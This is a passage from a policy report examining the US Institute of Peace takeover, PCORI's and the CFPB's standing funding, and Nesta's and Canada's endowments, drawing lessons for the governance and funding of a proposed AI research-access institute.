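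On paper the Institute of Peace had much stronger protection. Judge Beryl Howell's opinion in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, available on FindLaw, describes a board of fifteen voting directors. The secretaries of state and defence and the president of the National Defense University sit on it because of their jobs. The US president appoints the other twelve to four-year terms with the Senate's consent. No more than eight of the fifteen may belong to one party.

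The president may remove an appointed director for a felony conviction, malfeasance, persistent neglect of duty or inability to do the job. The president may also remove a director on the recommendation of eight directors, or with the agreement of majorities on four congressional committees. The committee route was always legally doubtful, because the Supreme Court has long been suspicious of laws that give Congress a part in dismissals.

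The institute could send its budget request directly to Congress, and the White House budget office could only comment on it. The institute could also keep appropriated money it had not spent. It owned its headquarters in central Washington, paid for with $70 million in private contributions and $99 million in special appropriations. A separate legal entity held its $25 million endowment, $15 million of which came from private donors.

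Two provisions of the US Institute of Peace's charter worked against it. If the institute closes, all its assets go to the Treasury. The charter also permits most of the institute's activities ("the Institute may") rather than requiring them. When Trump ordered the institute on 19 February 2025 to shrink to the minimum the law required, officials concluded that it needed little more than a board, a president and some reports to Congress.

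### The takeover of March 2025

On Friday 14 March the White House emailed the appointed directors to say that their positions were "terminated, effective immediately", the same words it later used for the National Science Board. It did not claim to use any of the statute's three routes for removing directors. That same day the three remaining directors, including Marco Rubio and Pete Hegseth, signed a resolution replacing the institute's president, George Moose, with Kenneth Jackson, an official from the federal aid agency.

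Moose refused to recognise the change. Staff twice turned away employees of DOGE, the cost-cutting initiative, who brought FBI agents on their second visit. Over the weekend, a federal prosecutor threatened to investigate anyone who obstructed access to the institute's computers.

Moose also suspended the contract of the institute's private security firm, in case officials put pressure on it. According to the institute's evidence, DOGE threatened the firm with the loss of all its government contracts, and on Monday five of the firm's employees entered the building with a physical key that the institute had not yet recovered. The institute called the Washington police to report trespassers, but the police let Jackson and the DOGE officials in and then escorted Moose and his staff out.

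By Wednesday some of the institute's technical staff had given DOGE access to its computer systems. By the end of March the new management had dismissed nearly all of the institute's more than 400 employees. Rubio and Hegseth replaced the endowment's officers and told the new ones to transfer its assets to the institute, which was to transfer everything to the General Services Administration, the government's property agency. The agency received the headquarters for free and leased it, or prepared to lease it, to the Labor Department.

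The White House defended the takeover on grounds of democratic control and thrift. iNFOnews' *Appeals court puts peace institute back in Trump administration hands* quotes White House spokesperson Anna Kelly as saying the institute cost taxpayers over $50 million a year "while failing to deliver peace". It is fair to ask whether an institute with such a broad purpose achieves enough to justify its funding, but Congress had decided to fund it, and the president could have asked Congress to stop.

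### Twenty months in court

Moose's allies sued the day after the police removed him. The table lists events in court alongside events at the institute. Most of the dates come from the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*.

| Date | In court | At the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2025 | Howell refuses an emergency order because the institute's legal status is unclear | DOGE gains access to the computers |
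| 1 April 2025 | Howell refuses to block the transfer of property | The property agency already has the building; almost all staff have lost their jobs |
| 19 May 2025 | Howell rules the takeover unlawful and void | The old board returns and tries to restart work |
| 27 June 2025 | An appeals panel suspends the ruling | The administration takes control again |
| 29 September 2025 | The appeals court pauses the case to wait for *Trump v. Slaughter* | The administration stays in control |
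| December 2025 | The case is still paused | The administration renames the institute after Trump |
| 29 June 2026 | The Supreme Court decides *Trump v. Slaughter* | The old board is still out of office |
| 30 September 2026 | A divided appeals panel bars officials from carving Trump's name into the building | His name stays up in bolted-on letters |

Howell called the takeover "a gross usurpation of power". She agreed with the administration that the institute is part of the federal government. But she found that it exercises no governmental power and sits outside the executive branch, because it studies and teaches rather than administering any law. She therefore found the limits on removal valid, and said they would be valid even if the institute were an executive body, because *Humphrey's Executor* allowed such protection for expert boards with little executive power.

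The appeals judges thought the government would probably win. They considered the institute's work abroad plainly executive, citing its discreet help with ceasefire efforts in the Philippines and talks about ending the war between Armenia and Azerbaijan. They saw even its fellowships and training for foreigners as exercises of American "soft power". The argument about work abroad is persuasive, but the one about soft power is too broad, since it would mean that a public university conducts foreign policy when it teaches foreign students. The panel was deciding only who should run the institute during the appeal, and its view of the merits does not bind the judges who decide the case.

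### The institute after Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court's decision removed Howell's second ground by overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The first ground survives if the appeals court agrees that the institute exercises no executive power. International IDEA's *United States of America* (2026) quotes the decision's phrase for the officials who must be removable at will, those under the president's "general administrative control". The old board now has to show that the institute is outside that control even though its directors include two cabinet members, which looks difficult, though not hopeless.

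The administration added Trump's name to the institute's building while the case was still pending, as Price and Fields (2025) reported in *Trump added his name to the U.S. Institute of Peace building*. By September 2026 the ousted directors were asking a court to stop the name from being permanently carved there, according to Fayaz (2026) in *Another DC institution battles Trump over putting his name on building*. Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026) reported that the order they won lasts only until the court decides the appeal, with arguments to follow in November. On 17 November, Birle (2026) reported in *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* that the appeals court was considering removals from two small government boards, probably including the institute's.

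The same court has upheld some protections. On 10 November it ruled that Kari Lake, who ran Voice of America's parent agency, had unlawfully tried to dismiss the broadcaster's director, Michael Abramowitz (Katz 2026, *Appeals Court Rules Kari Lake Illegally Fired Voice of America Director*). The president does not appoint this director, and the law requires an advisory board to approve a dismissal. Trump had removed nearly all of the board's members in January 2025, so the board could not approve this one.

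### Who should appoint an AI institute's board

If Congress chartered an AI access institute in the same form and let the president appoint its directors, a new president could try to repeat the March 2025 takeover, and would have a better legal argument for it after *Trump v. Slaughter*. An institute that gave computing time only to American universities could argue that it exercised no executive power, but one that tested models jointly with the UK or gave fellowships to foreign researchers would also face the soft-power argument.

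The safest change is to have the government appoint only a minority of the institute's directors, because the third part of the test for a government corporation is whether the government appoints a majority. Universities and scientific societies could choose the rest. Giving most of the appointments to the head of GAO, as at PCORI, would help less. It would keep those appointments from the president, but GAO is part of the government, so the government would still appoint a majority. The drawback of this independence is that directors whom no elected official chose would distribute public money. Congress could require audits and published decisions, and would still control the appropriation.

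If the president has to appoint a majority, the charter should at least limit what the officials who sit on the board by virtue of their office can do alone. At the Institute of Peace, three such directors acted as the whole board after the White House dismissed the others. A charter could require a majority of all fifteen seats, filled or vacant, to replace the head, sell property or change the officers of a related fund. The rule should exempt routine computing allocations.

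### Who should hold the accounts and contracts

The US Institute of Peace's endowment was a separate legal entity, but whoever controlled the institute could replace the endowment's officers, so the separation lasted about two weeks. A reserve fund protects an AI institute only if the people who appoint the fund's trustees do not also control the institute. Computing contracts need the same separation, because if the institute signs them itself, whoever captures its board can cancel them or cut off particular researchers. A university consortium could instead sign them under a five-year award, as with the NAIRR operations centre. A new board would then have to break an agreement with an outside party that has its own lawyers and a reason to contest the cancellation.

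Suppliers will not defend an institute that has lost its board. A cloud company that sells billions of dollars of services to federal agencies has far more to lose than the Institute of Peace's security firm did, so it would probably hand over the administrator's account to an official who presented a resolution naming a new director. An AI institute could lose control of its systems this way before a judge had read the complaint, and those systems might contain unreleased models, developers' trade secrets and the private chat records that researchers study.

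Developers could reduce some of these risks by keeping the encryption keys to their own models, and data providers could require the institute to delete or return their records if control changed in breach of the charter. These terms would also reassure companies deciding whether to share anything. But enforcing them would cut off the research access they are meant to protect, so each agreement should let projects already under way finish at a university that meets the same security rules.

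### How long the money has to last

Howell ruled 62 days after the suit was filed, which is quick for a case of this kind. The appeals court suspended her ruling 39 days later. By early December 2026 the dispute had lasted more than twenty months.

An AI institute that spends $20 million a year and has a $5 million reserve could pay its bills for about 91 days. On the Institute of Peace's timetable, it would have lasted past the first judgment but run out of money ten days before the stay. It would have needed about $34 million to last until December 2026. By the White House's figure for the Institute of Peace's costs, that institute's $25 million would have covered six months at most, even if the old board had kept control of the money. An AI institute could stretch its reserve by running only its computers and a small security team, but its testers would have found other jobs by the time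 it won in court.

A reserve of this size can help in court only against an unlawful takeover, and only if the ousted directors or an independent trustee can spend it. Congress is entitled to rescind funding, so after a rescission the reserve would instead pay for an orderly closure or a search for other funders. CPB had a little over two months left in its last funded year, and some of the stations it supported had no realistic prospect of replacing their grants in that time. A year's notice would let most doctoral students using an access institution finish the experiments they had started. The charter could secure part of that protection by requiring the institute to set aside the full cost of each computing award at the time of the award, instead of relying on the next year's appropriation. The institute would support fewer projects in its first year, but if an outside operator already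 held the money, Congress could no longer cut researchers off halfway through their work.

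## Funding outside annual appropriations: PCORI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

In 2010, Congress used mandatory appropriations to fund two institutions outside the yearly budget process. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI) pays for studies that compare medical treatments. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) regulates mortgages, credit cards and other consumer finance. At the end of 2025, the CFPB came within days of running out of money because its acting director refused to request any. This cannot happen to PCORI, because the law sets its funding in advance and nobody has to request it.

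### PCORI's board

The Affordable Care Act created PCORI as a private nonprofit corporation, according to Sarata's briefing for Congress, *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Expired in FY2019* (2019). PCORI funds research that compares existing treatments. A drug company has little reason to pay for a trial that might favour a rival's product, much as an AI developer has little reason to pay for a study that might embarrass it.

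The head of GAO appoints almost all of PCORI's board. The original law had that official fill 19 of the 21 seats, with set numbers for patients, doctors, insurers, drug and device makers and others. The directors of two federal health agencies hold the remaining seats. This makes it hard for a president to dismiss the whole board by email, as Trump did with the National Science Board.

GAO is a possible weak point. The president nominates its head for a 15-year term, subject to Senate confirmation, and in 2026 it had only an acting head. The next permanent head will choose most of PCORI's governors as their six-year terms end. A president could use the nomination to change the board, but this would take several years and the Senate's cooperation.

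### Where PCORI's money comes from

PCORI's trust fund originally had three sources of income, as the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029* explains. A 2019 renewal reduced them to two. The U.S. Code's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* sets the Treasury's payments for each year.

| Source | Fiscal 2010–2019 | Fiscal 2020–2029 |
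|---|---|---|
| General Treasury money | $10 million in 2010, $50 million in 2011, then $150 million a year | $275.5 million in 2020, rising to $399 million in 2029 |
| Fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own staff | $1 per covered person in 2013 and $2 in 2014, then rising with health spending | Continues |
| Transfers from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people | A similar charge per member, from 2013 | None |

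The fee was the largest source in the first decade. It raised $210 million in 2015 and $252 million in 2016, according to the Partnership to Improve Patient Care's *Primer*. PCORI receives 80 per cent of the fund, and the Department of Health and Human Services receives the rest, mostly to spread the findings and train researchers.

An apportionment on OpenOMB's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund* page shows that OMB still has to release the money, so OMB could try to slow the payments. But the apportionment lists the account as open from 2010 to 2029, so the money does not expire each September. A pocket rescission works only shortly before a deadline, and PCORI's main deadline is three years away.

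### The lapse and renewal of 2019

The original law funded PCORI only through fiscal 2019, which ended on 30 September. The National Health Council's *NHC Focus on* PCORI's renewal gave a later date, 21 November, when the autumn's first continuing resolution ran out. Congress had therefore probably added some short-term money. By late November, Sarata's briefing described the funding as expired.

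PCORI could keep paying for studies it had already set money aside for, but it could not safely promise to fund new ones. This matters because its trials often take five years. It also had to spend much of its tenth year persuading Congress to keep it.

Four senators, two from each party, introduced a ten-year renewal of PCORI on 19 November (Rasouli, *Senators Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Reauthorize PCORI for 10 Years*). Congress put the renewal into a year-end spending package that President Trump signed on 20 December. Trump had campaigned on repealing the Affordable Care Act, which created PCORI, but he signed the renewal because it was a small part of a law he wanted.

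PCORI's supporters made some concessions. The new law replaced the transfers from Medicare with larger payments from the Treasury, according to the Partnership to Improve Patient Care's *Friends of PCORI Reauthorization Coalition Commends Congress for Extending Funding*. The law also allowed up to two more board seats for insurers and employers, and required PCORI to consider the economic effects of treatments as well as the medical ones. None of this changed PCORI's purpose. An AI institution might have to give up more, because developers would have a strong interest in the terms of access and could use the renewal to get them changed.

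### The attempt to rescind a year of PCORI's money

In June 2026 the appropriations committees threatened PCORI's funding, which was supposed to be safe from them. A proposed spending bill for fiscal 2027 provided that the trust fund's money for that year would be "permanently rescinded". METAvivor (2026), a charity that funds research on advanced breast cancer, quoted the provision in a letter urging leaders of the House and Senate subcommittees to reject it.

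The provision probably came from the House, where the committee finished its spending bills that month. The committee approved the health bill on a party-line vote, so the bill's prospects on the floor were uncertain, according to the Association for Clinical and Translational Science's *News from the Hill* (2026). The Senate subcommittee looked less hostile, since its chair, Shelley Moore Capito, was one of the four senators who had proposed the ten-year renewal in 2019.

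Appropriators may want to cancel PCORI's funding even if they have no objection to its work. When a spending bill cancels mandatory funds, congressional budget rules usually count the amount as a saving, which the committee can then spend on programmes it prefers. The Treasury's payment for 2027 is $363.5 million, and the provision seems broad enough to cancel the revenue from the insurance fee as well.

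Still, under existing law, PCORI's opponents need both chambers and the president's signature to cancel its funding. If Congress can't agree on a health bill and passes another stopgap, PCORI should keep its funding.

The trust fund also supports the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, which is part of the health department and has fared worse. Roll Call's *HHS research agency ends funding for dozens of health studies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency ended grants for dozens of studies, many of which it had already delayed indefinitely. It is unclear whether any trust fund money paid for these grants. If it did, the terminations would show that a trust fund does little for researchers when a department controls the awards. PCORI makes its own awards, so the health secretary cannot cancel them.

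PCORI's trust fund next expires on 30 September 2029, eight months after a new presidential term begins. After that date nobody may spend money from the fund, and any remaining money returns to the Treasury, according to FindLaw's *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*. PCORI already has commitments that run past the deadline. For example, it is funding a trial of lower starting doses for older patients through November 2029, according to METAvivor's letter. The 2026 fight was over a single year's money, but the party-line vote suggests that the next renewal will be harder than the last.

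### The CFPB's draw on the Federal Reserve

Congress gave the CFPB a different kind of standing funding. Each quarter the director determines how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings". The Federal Reserve earns most of its income from interest on the securities it owns. The law originally capped the transfers at 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

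Congress chose this arrangement after the 2008 financial crisis, when it concluded that unreliable funding had made regulators slow to respond to mortgage abuses. A Senate committee called assured funding "absolutely essential" to a financial regulator's independence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law also bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the transfers.

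The arrangement gives the director far more control over the budget than most agency heads have. The bureau's yearly requests have ranged from $161 million in fiscal 2011 to $729 million in fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service (2026) links the swings to changes in leadership.

A lenders' association challenged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding under the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which lets money leave the Treasury only through "Appropriations made by Law". The Supreme Court rejected the challenge seven to two in May 2024. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a law satisfies the clause if it identifies a source of public money and the purposes for which an agency may spend it, so Congress does not have to vote on the sum every year.

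In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the rule that a president could remove the bureau's director only for cause (The Washington Times, 2025). Appropriations committees still could not withhold the bureau's money, but the bureau received it only if the director requested it, and a president could now replace any director who was willing to do so.

### The refusal to request money

On 7 February 2025 Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, acting head of the CFPB. The next day Vought asked the Federal Reserve for $0 for the following quarter, saying the bureau had enough in reserve. The staff union sued over his wider efforts to shut the bureau down, and in March Judge Amy Berman Jackson issued an injunction that stopped him from dismissing most of the workforce.

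By November the reserves were nearly gone. Vought, who had said in October that he wanted to "close down the agency", now relied on a new memo in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits. The Federal Reserve had been running at a loss since late 2022, when it raised interest rates and began paying more to banks that keep money with it. On this theory, the Federal Reserve had no earnings to transfer, and the bureau could not lawfully ask it for money.

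Vought reported the shortfall in letters to the president and Congress. The California court treated this as a request for an appropriation, but Consumer Finance Monitor, a law firm's blog, noted that Vought did not ask for any money in the letters.

On 30 December, days before the bureau would probably have been unable to pay its staff (Fortune, 2025), Jackson ruled that the injunction required Vought to keep requesting funds. Jackson called the theory a "transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (quoted in Mealey's, *CFPB Firings Preliminary Injunction Clarified After En Banc Rehearing Granted*, 2026). Ten days after the ruling, Vought requested $145 million.

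#### The argument over earnings

The administration's reading has some support. Dictionaries often define earnings as what remains after expenses, and businesses use the word that way. A lawyer could also argue that Congress meant to fund the bureau from money that the Federal Reserve would otherwise send to the Treasury, and there is no such money in a year of losses.

But in March 2026, Judge Edward Davila found serious problems with this argument in a separate California case. The memo subtracted only interest from the Federal Reserve's revenue and ignored its other expenses, so its measure was not really profit either. The Federal Reserve does not report that measure, and it had kept funding the bureau through years of losses. The bureau itself had argued in 2024 that earnings meant income. Congress also lowered the cap in 2025, while the Federal Reserve was mostly still losing money,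 and the Congressional Budget Office expected the lower cap to affect transfers from 2026. Davila added that the bureau's director had no authority to calculate another institution's earnings.

The practical consequences also count against the theory. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which represented current and former members of Congress, argued that under this theory the bureau would lose its funding during economic shocks, when consumers need it most.

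Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson is wrong* (2026) defends the memo and argues that Jackson's reading creates a serious problem under the Appropriations Clause. That argument seems hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2024 decision, although the Court did not have to define "combined earnings" in that case.

A third judge, in Oregon, reached the same conclusion in September 2026 and also found the refusal unconstitutional, as Berry reported in *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (2026). The Office of the Attorney General of Maryland, one of the parties, reported in *Attorney General Brown Announces Win in CFPB Funding Lawsuit* that the court held that Vought had violated the separation of powers and that his successor, Mark Paoletta, must request the necessary funds. The administration can still appeal.

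### Smaller requests under court order

The courts made the acting director request money, but they did not restore the bureau's old budget.

| Quarter of fiscal 2026 | Amount requested |
|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $0 |
| January–March 2026 | $145 million |
| April–June 2026 | $75.8 million |
| July–September 2026 | $51.7 million |
| Total | $272.5 million |

The bureau could have requested up to $466.8 million for the year, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Fed transfers funds to CFPB for agency operations* (2026). Its request was 58 per cent of that maximum and 37 per cent of its fiscal 2024 request.

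Even these amounts were larger than the bureau's leaders wanted. In March Vought told the Federal Reserve that the $75.8 million did not reflect what he believed the bureau reasonably needed, according to Orrick's *CFPB submits $75.8M budget request to Fed for third quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau used almost the same words in its July *Funds Transfer Request, FY 2026 Quarter 4* (2026).

A judge has trouble doing more because the law lets the director decide the amount. Davila ordered the bureau to keep requesting "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary", but a director who wants to nearly eliminate the bureau will set a low amount. Jackson's injunction was stricter because it required the request to cover the bureau's legal duties, but she still had no fixed figure to enforce.

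PCORI's law avoids this problem by setting a sum for each year. A hostile official would have to withhold money that the law plainly provides, and could not claim discretion to do so. An AI access institution should have the same protection. If Congress wants to let the director request more in some years, it could set a minimum that the Treasury pays automatically.

### The lower cap

In July 2025, Congress cut the CFPB's funding cap from 12 per cent to 6.5 per cent in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending law. At the old rate, the limit for fiscal 2026 would have been about $862 million instead of $466.8 million.

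Republicans cut the CFPB's funding cap through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate change taxes and mandatory spending by a simple majority. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50. Senate Republicans had first proposed cutting the cap to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke reconciliation rules, which exclude provisions that are mainly about policy. Because of that advice, the CFPB kept a little over half of its maximum funding.

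Reconciliation is a particular danger for mandatory funding because it lets a bare majority cut the money without bargaining with the minority party. Rescission posed a similar danger to CPB's advance appropriations.

The lower cap also gave the bureau's leaders a reason to cut staff. In March 2026 they proposed reducing the workforce from 1,174 to 556. In June the federal appeals court in Washington refused to let them start the cuts immediately and sent the plan to Jackson for review (Orrick, *En banc D.C. Circuit denies CFPB motion to modify stay*, 2026). The two sides paused the dispute in July while Brian Johnson, Trump's nominee for director, awaited confirmation, and the injunction remained in place (The National Law Review, *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan*, 2026).

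Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* reported that the administration warned the bureau could run out of cash for its current staff as early as October. The cap limits what the bureau can afford, since it is well below the fiscal 2024 budget. But much of the shortage was its leaders' choice, because they did not request $194 million of the bureau's fiscal 2026 allowance.

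### The objection from democratic control

The main argument against standing funding is that it weakens voters' control over public money. When Congress must approve an agency's budget every year, its members can ask what the agency achieved and refuse to pay for failure. Officials have less reason to answer to Congress if their funding doesn't depend on that vote. In his dissent from the 2024 decision, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's test would let Congress give an agency an open-ended source of money forever.

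The usual replies are that Congress can set an expiry date, limit the amount and order audits. PCORI's law does all three. When the funding expired in 2019, Congress had to reconsider PCORI, and it changed the institute's board and sources of income before renewing the funding. GAO, which must review PCORI's work, found that PCORI and the health department had continued to carry out the research activities the law required, and traced about $3.6 billion that they allocated between 2010 and 2019.

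The CFPB's funding has a cap but no expiry date, which makes Alito's objection stronger in its case. Congress can still change the law, as it did in 2025. Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'* reports that Vought urged a House committee in July 2026 to restrict the bureau's funding further. However, an agency's opponents may need years to assemble a majority to change the law, and meanwhile the agency can fine companies that had no say in its budget.

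As with dismissal at will, the case for political control is weaker for an AI institution that only gives researchers computing time or access to models. An expiry date and regular audits should be enough.

GAO can audit whether an institution spent its money lawfully and did its assigned work, but whether that work is still worth paying for is a political question. Of these safeguards, only an expiry date requires Congress to decide that question.

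Vought's refusal cannot be defended as a return to democratic control. Elected members of Congress had decided how to fund the CFPB, and when they reconsidered in July 2025, they lowered the cap but kept the arrangement. Vought, as acting director, then tried to cut the funding to zero without asking them.

### Whether ten years suits AI research

Ten years is a reasonable period for medical research, where a single trial can take five years and the basic method changes slowly, but it is a long time in AI. If Congress had passed a ten-year AI law in 2016, it would have planned for a field without ChatGPT, and the law would only now be expiring.

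The amount of money is the hardest thing to get right. PCORI's payments from the Treasury grow by about 4 per cent a year. If the hypothetical broker programme received $20 million in its first year and grew at the same rate, it would have about $24 million in its fifth. If the cost of comparable research rose by 40 per cent a year, the programme would need $77 million that year to support the same amount of work. Costs could also fall if computing got cheaper or developers offered free access, and the programme might then have more money than it could use well.

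But an institution's need for cleared staff and secure systems changes slowly, and those staff and systems take years to replace. That is a good reason to guarantee the institution's existence for ten years, even if nobody can say how many processors it will need in the eighth year.

Congress could therefore fund running costs and new computing time separately. A mandatory appropriation might provide $8 million of the invented programme's $20 million each year for ten years, to pay for staff, security and projects already under way. The other $12 million, for new computing time, could come from ordinary appropriations that Congress adjusts as prices and models change. A hostile committee could still stop new projects for a year or two, but that would not close the institution.

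The law should specify whom the institution serves but allow what it provides to change. A duty to give outside researchers "access to the models, computing power and data that their studies require" would remain relevant longer than a list of hardware as technology changes.

An expiry date in the middle of a presidential term would be safer than one in the first year, like PCORI's in 2029, which gives a new administration an early chance to end an institution it has barely dealt with. Congress also tends to miss deadlines, as it did in 2019, so the law could continue the basic $8 million for two years after the expiry date if Congress has not voted on a renewal. Researchers could then finish most of the work they had started.

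## Endowments: Nesta, Canada's foundations and the cost of endowing an AI access institution

An endowed institution is funded by the returns on its own capital, whereas PCORI's trust fund depends on payments set by law. In theory, an endowed institution never has to ask a legislature for money again. Britain endowed an innovation agency, Nesta, in 1998 and let it leave government with its capital in 2012. From 1997, Canada paid billions of dollars in advance to a group of foundations, but later closed one of the two largest and moved the other to regular funding.

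### Nesta under ministerial control

Parliament created the National Endowment for Science, Technology and the Arts (NESTA) in 1998, with capital from the National Lottery, to support inventors and other talented people. The organisation, now called Nesta, says the aim was to back risky ideas over many years without depending on "government funding cycles and shifts in the political wind".

Nesta's first endowment was £200 million and earned about £8 million a year, according to ArtsProfessional. The UK Government's *Increase of Endowment* order (2003) allowed a minister to add £95 million, and a second order (2006) allowed five payments of £15 million. The total would be £370 million, but Nesta counts only £325 million. The orders did not require the payments, so the minister may have paid only about £50 million of the £95 million.

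NESTA had a secure income but little control over its capital. Under the UK's *National Lottery Act 1998*, it needed a minister's approval to spend any of the endowment. The National Debt Commissioners, a government body, normally invested the money on NESTA's instructions, but the minister could override them. If NESTA disobeyed a financial direction, the minister could reclaim some or all of the endowment. This money had to go back to the lottery fund, so the minister could not use it to fill a gap in the general budget.

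### The 2010 review and the move to a charity

In October 2010 the UK's new coalition government published a review of 901 public bodies and proposed that 192 of them should stop being public bodies (Parallel Parliament, 2010). The government asked whether each body performed a technical function, needed political impartiality or had to establish facts independently. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *NESTA* (2012) explains that NESTA met none of these tests, although the government valued its work. An AI testing body would have a good case on all three, while a broker that only hands out computing time might struggle to make one.

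NESTA's statutory status did not stop the change, because the Public Bodies Act 2011 let ministers abolish any body on a long list by order, with Parliament's approval. The department consulted on the plan and found strong support, but 11 of the 27 responses came from NESTA, its chair and trustees of the old and new bodies.

On 1 April 2012 the government abolished NESTA as a public body and transferred its endowment, which it had valued at £321 million, to a charitable trust. A new charity took over the staff and became the trust's only trustee.

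| | 1998 to March 2012 | Since April 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Public body created by statute | Charity that runs a separate charitable trust |
| Who chooses the board | A minister | The charity's own trustees |
| Who directs the investments | NESTA, subject to a minister's directions | The charity, under the trust deed |
| Who can spend capital | NESTA, with a minister's approval | The charity, if the trust keeps at least £260 million |
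| What ministers can still do | Reclaim up to the whole endowment if NESTA disobeys a financial direction | Appoint a "Protector", who checks that the charity runs the trust properly |

The government could have asked Parliament to take the money instead, but it had less than the full £321 million to gain. Most of the endowment was in government bonds, and the department's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2012) says the trust would stay in the public sector for accounting purposes, because moving it out would have raised reported public debt. A minister, Baroness Wilcox, promised that the Treasury would not try to control how the charity spent the money.

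In the same House of Lords debate (Hansard, 2012), Baroness Hayter objected that the public would lose its say over money it had spent on lottery tickets. She said the Protector could check that the charity followed its rules but could not ask whether it might have funded better projects. Her description was accurate, and keeping ministers away from the money means giving up that public control.

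### The trust since 2012

The Nesta Trust held £418 million in March 2025, according to its *Annual Report and Financial Statements* (2025). That is 30 per cent more than in 2012, but British consumer prices rose by roughly 40 per cent over the same period, so the endowment is worth less in real terms. It has paid for more than a decade of work and survived the change of governing party in 2024.

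In the year to March 2025, the trust spent £36 million, more than its £17 million of income and £13 million of investment gains combined. Its trustee acknowledges that the investments lost some of their real value that year.

The first Protector's term ended in March 2022, and changes of minister interrupted the search for a successor. More than three years later the post was still empty, though the former Protector had agreed to carry on as an adviser with the same powers. An AI institution's deed should let someone else, such as a court or an audit body, fill a post like this if the minister fails to.

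Nesta's independence also allows it to change its mission. It began by helping individual inventors and now works on social problems such as health inequality. Its charitable purposes are broad enough to cover both. Trustees could similarly shift an AI access institution from serving outside researchers to advising companies, unless its deed made research access the main purpose.

### Canada's advance payments

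By March 2004 the Canadian government had paid more than C$9 billion to foundations, which are non-profit corporations outside direct ministerial control. The Auditor General of Canada's *Accountability of Foundations* (2005) lists the Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment and buildings, as the largest recipient, with C$3.65 billion. The Canada Millennium Scholarship Foundation had received C$2.5 billion. A year later a committee of the Senate of Canada (2005) put the total at C$10.5 billion for 23 foundations.

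People often called these payments endowments, but just C$389 million of the C$9 billion went to funds that could spend only their earnings. Most of the other foundations could also spend their capital over a period of years.

The government recorded each payment to the foundations as spending in the year it made the transfer, which reduced its reported surplus. But about C$7.7 billion was still in the foundations' accounts in March 2004. The Auditor General suspected that this accounting advantage had influenced the foundations' design. If so, they were independent partly because the government wanted to move money out of its own accounts.

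### The accountability objection

The Auditor General of Canada's *Placing the Public's Money Beyond Parliament's Reach* (2002) argued that paying for a programme in advance removes members of parliament's yearly chance to question it. The government appointed only a minority of each foundation's directors, and ministers had few ways to put things right if a foundation failed or its purpose became outdated. The Auditor General could examine how a department set up a payment, but not how the foundation then used it. The government paid C$50 million to a new sustainable technology foundation before Parliament had explicitly approved the project or the money.

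The 2005 audit found better reporting but still called overall progress "unsatisfactory". It warned that paying so much in advance could limit the choices of future parliaments.

The government rejected that conclusion, replying that the foundations already faced financial audits, independent evaluations and checks on whether they followed their funding agreements. It had argued earlier that making the Auditor General their auditor could undermine their independence and make them less useful. But the audit found that ministers had the right to order compliance checks under eight of the agreements and had neither started nor planned any.

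The government's argument about audits is weak, because an auditor who reports to Parliament can embarrass a foundation but cannot redirect its grants. GAO reviews PCORI's work with no obvious loss of independence for PCORI. The government had a better case for resisting the Auditor General's other request, that ministers be able to step in when circumstances change. A new minister could describe almost any change of policy as a change of circumstances. An endowed AI institution should therefore accept performance audits, but ministers should be able to intervene only if it seriously breaches its funding agreement.

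### One foundation renewed, one closed

The Millennium Scholarship Foundation had enough money for about ten years. The Conservatives inherited it when they took power in 2006 and announced in the 2008 budget that they would not renew it. It kept making awards until its mandate ended in January 2010. According to *Millennium foundation winds down* (Tamburri, 2009), it had awarded about 750,000 bursaries and scholarships worth more than C$2 billion since 2000.

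Under the foundation's original rules, any leftover money would go to eligible public institutions. In 2008, Parliament replaced those rules with provisions that now appear alongside the Government of Canada's *Budget Implementation Act, 1998*. Under the new provisions, the remaining public money went to the federal treasury and unused donations went back to donors. The sum was probably small, because the foundation was expected to spend almost everything first, according to testimony recorded by openparliament.ca (2008). But Parliament could have passed the same law in 2004, when the foundation still held almost C$2 billion.

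The government replaced the foundation's bursaries with a grant programme worth C$350 million in its first year. University Affairs' *Modest budget finds funds for postsecondary sector* describes this as the same level of support. The government did not replace the merit scholarships, and by late 2009 no one had taken over the foundation's research on access to higher education. That research had annoyed student groups because it suggested that tuition fees were not the only important barrier.

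The Canada Foundation for Innovation did much better under the same government, which gave it another C$600 million in the 2009 budget. One likely reason is that a department could easily send money to students itself, but choosing laboratory equipment requires expert reviewers. The foundation also generally pays no more than 40 per cent of a project's cost, so provinces, companies and universities have money at stake in its survival.

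However, the foundation lost its advance funding. The Canada Foundation for Innovation's *Corporate plan 2026–27* (2026) reports that it received C$4.39 billion between 1997 and 2009 and earned C$1.73 billion in interest on it. From 2014 the government used contribution agreements, which attach more conditions and allow audits. The current agreement provides up to C$450.55 million a year. The foundation calls this funding permanent, but the government has amended the agreement seven times since 2019 and is discussing a reorganisation of federal research funding. The foundation survived, but it now depends on the government of the day much as other research funders do.

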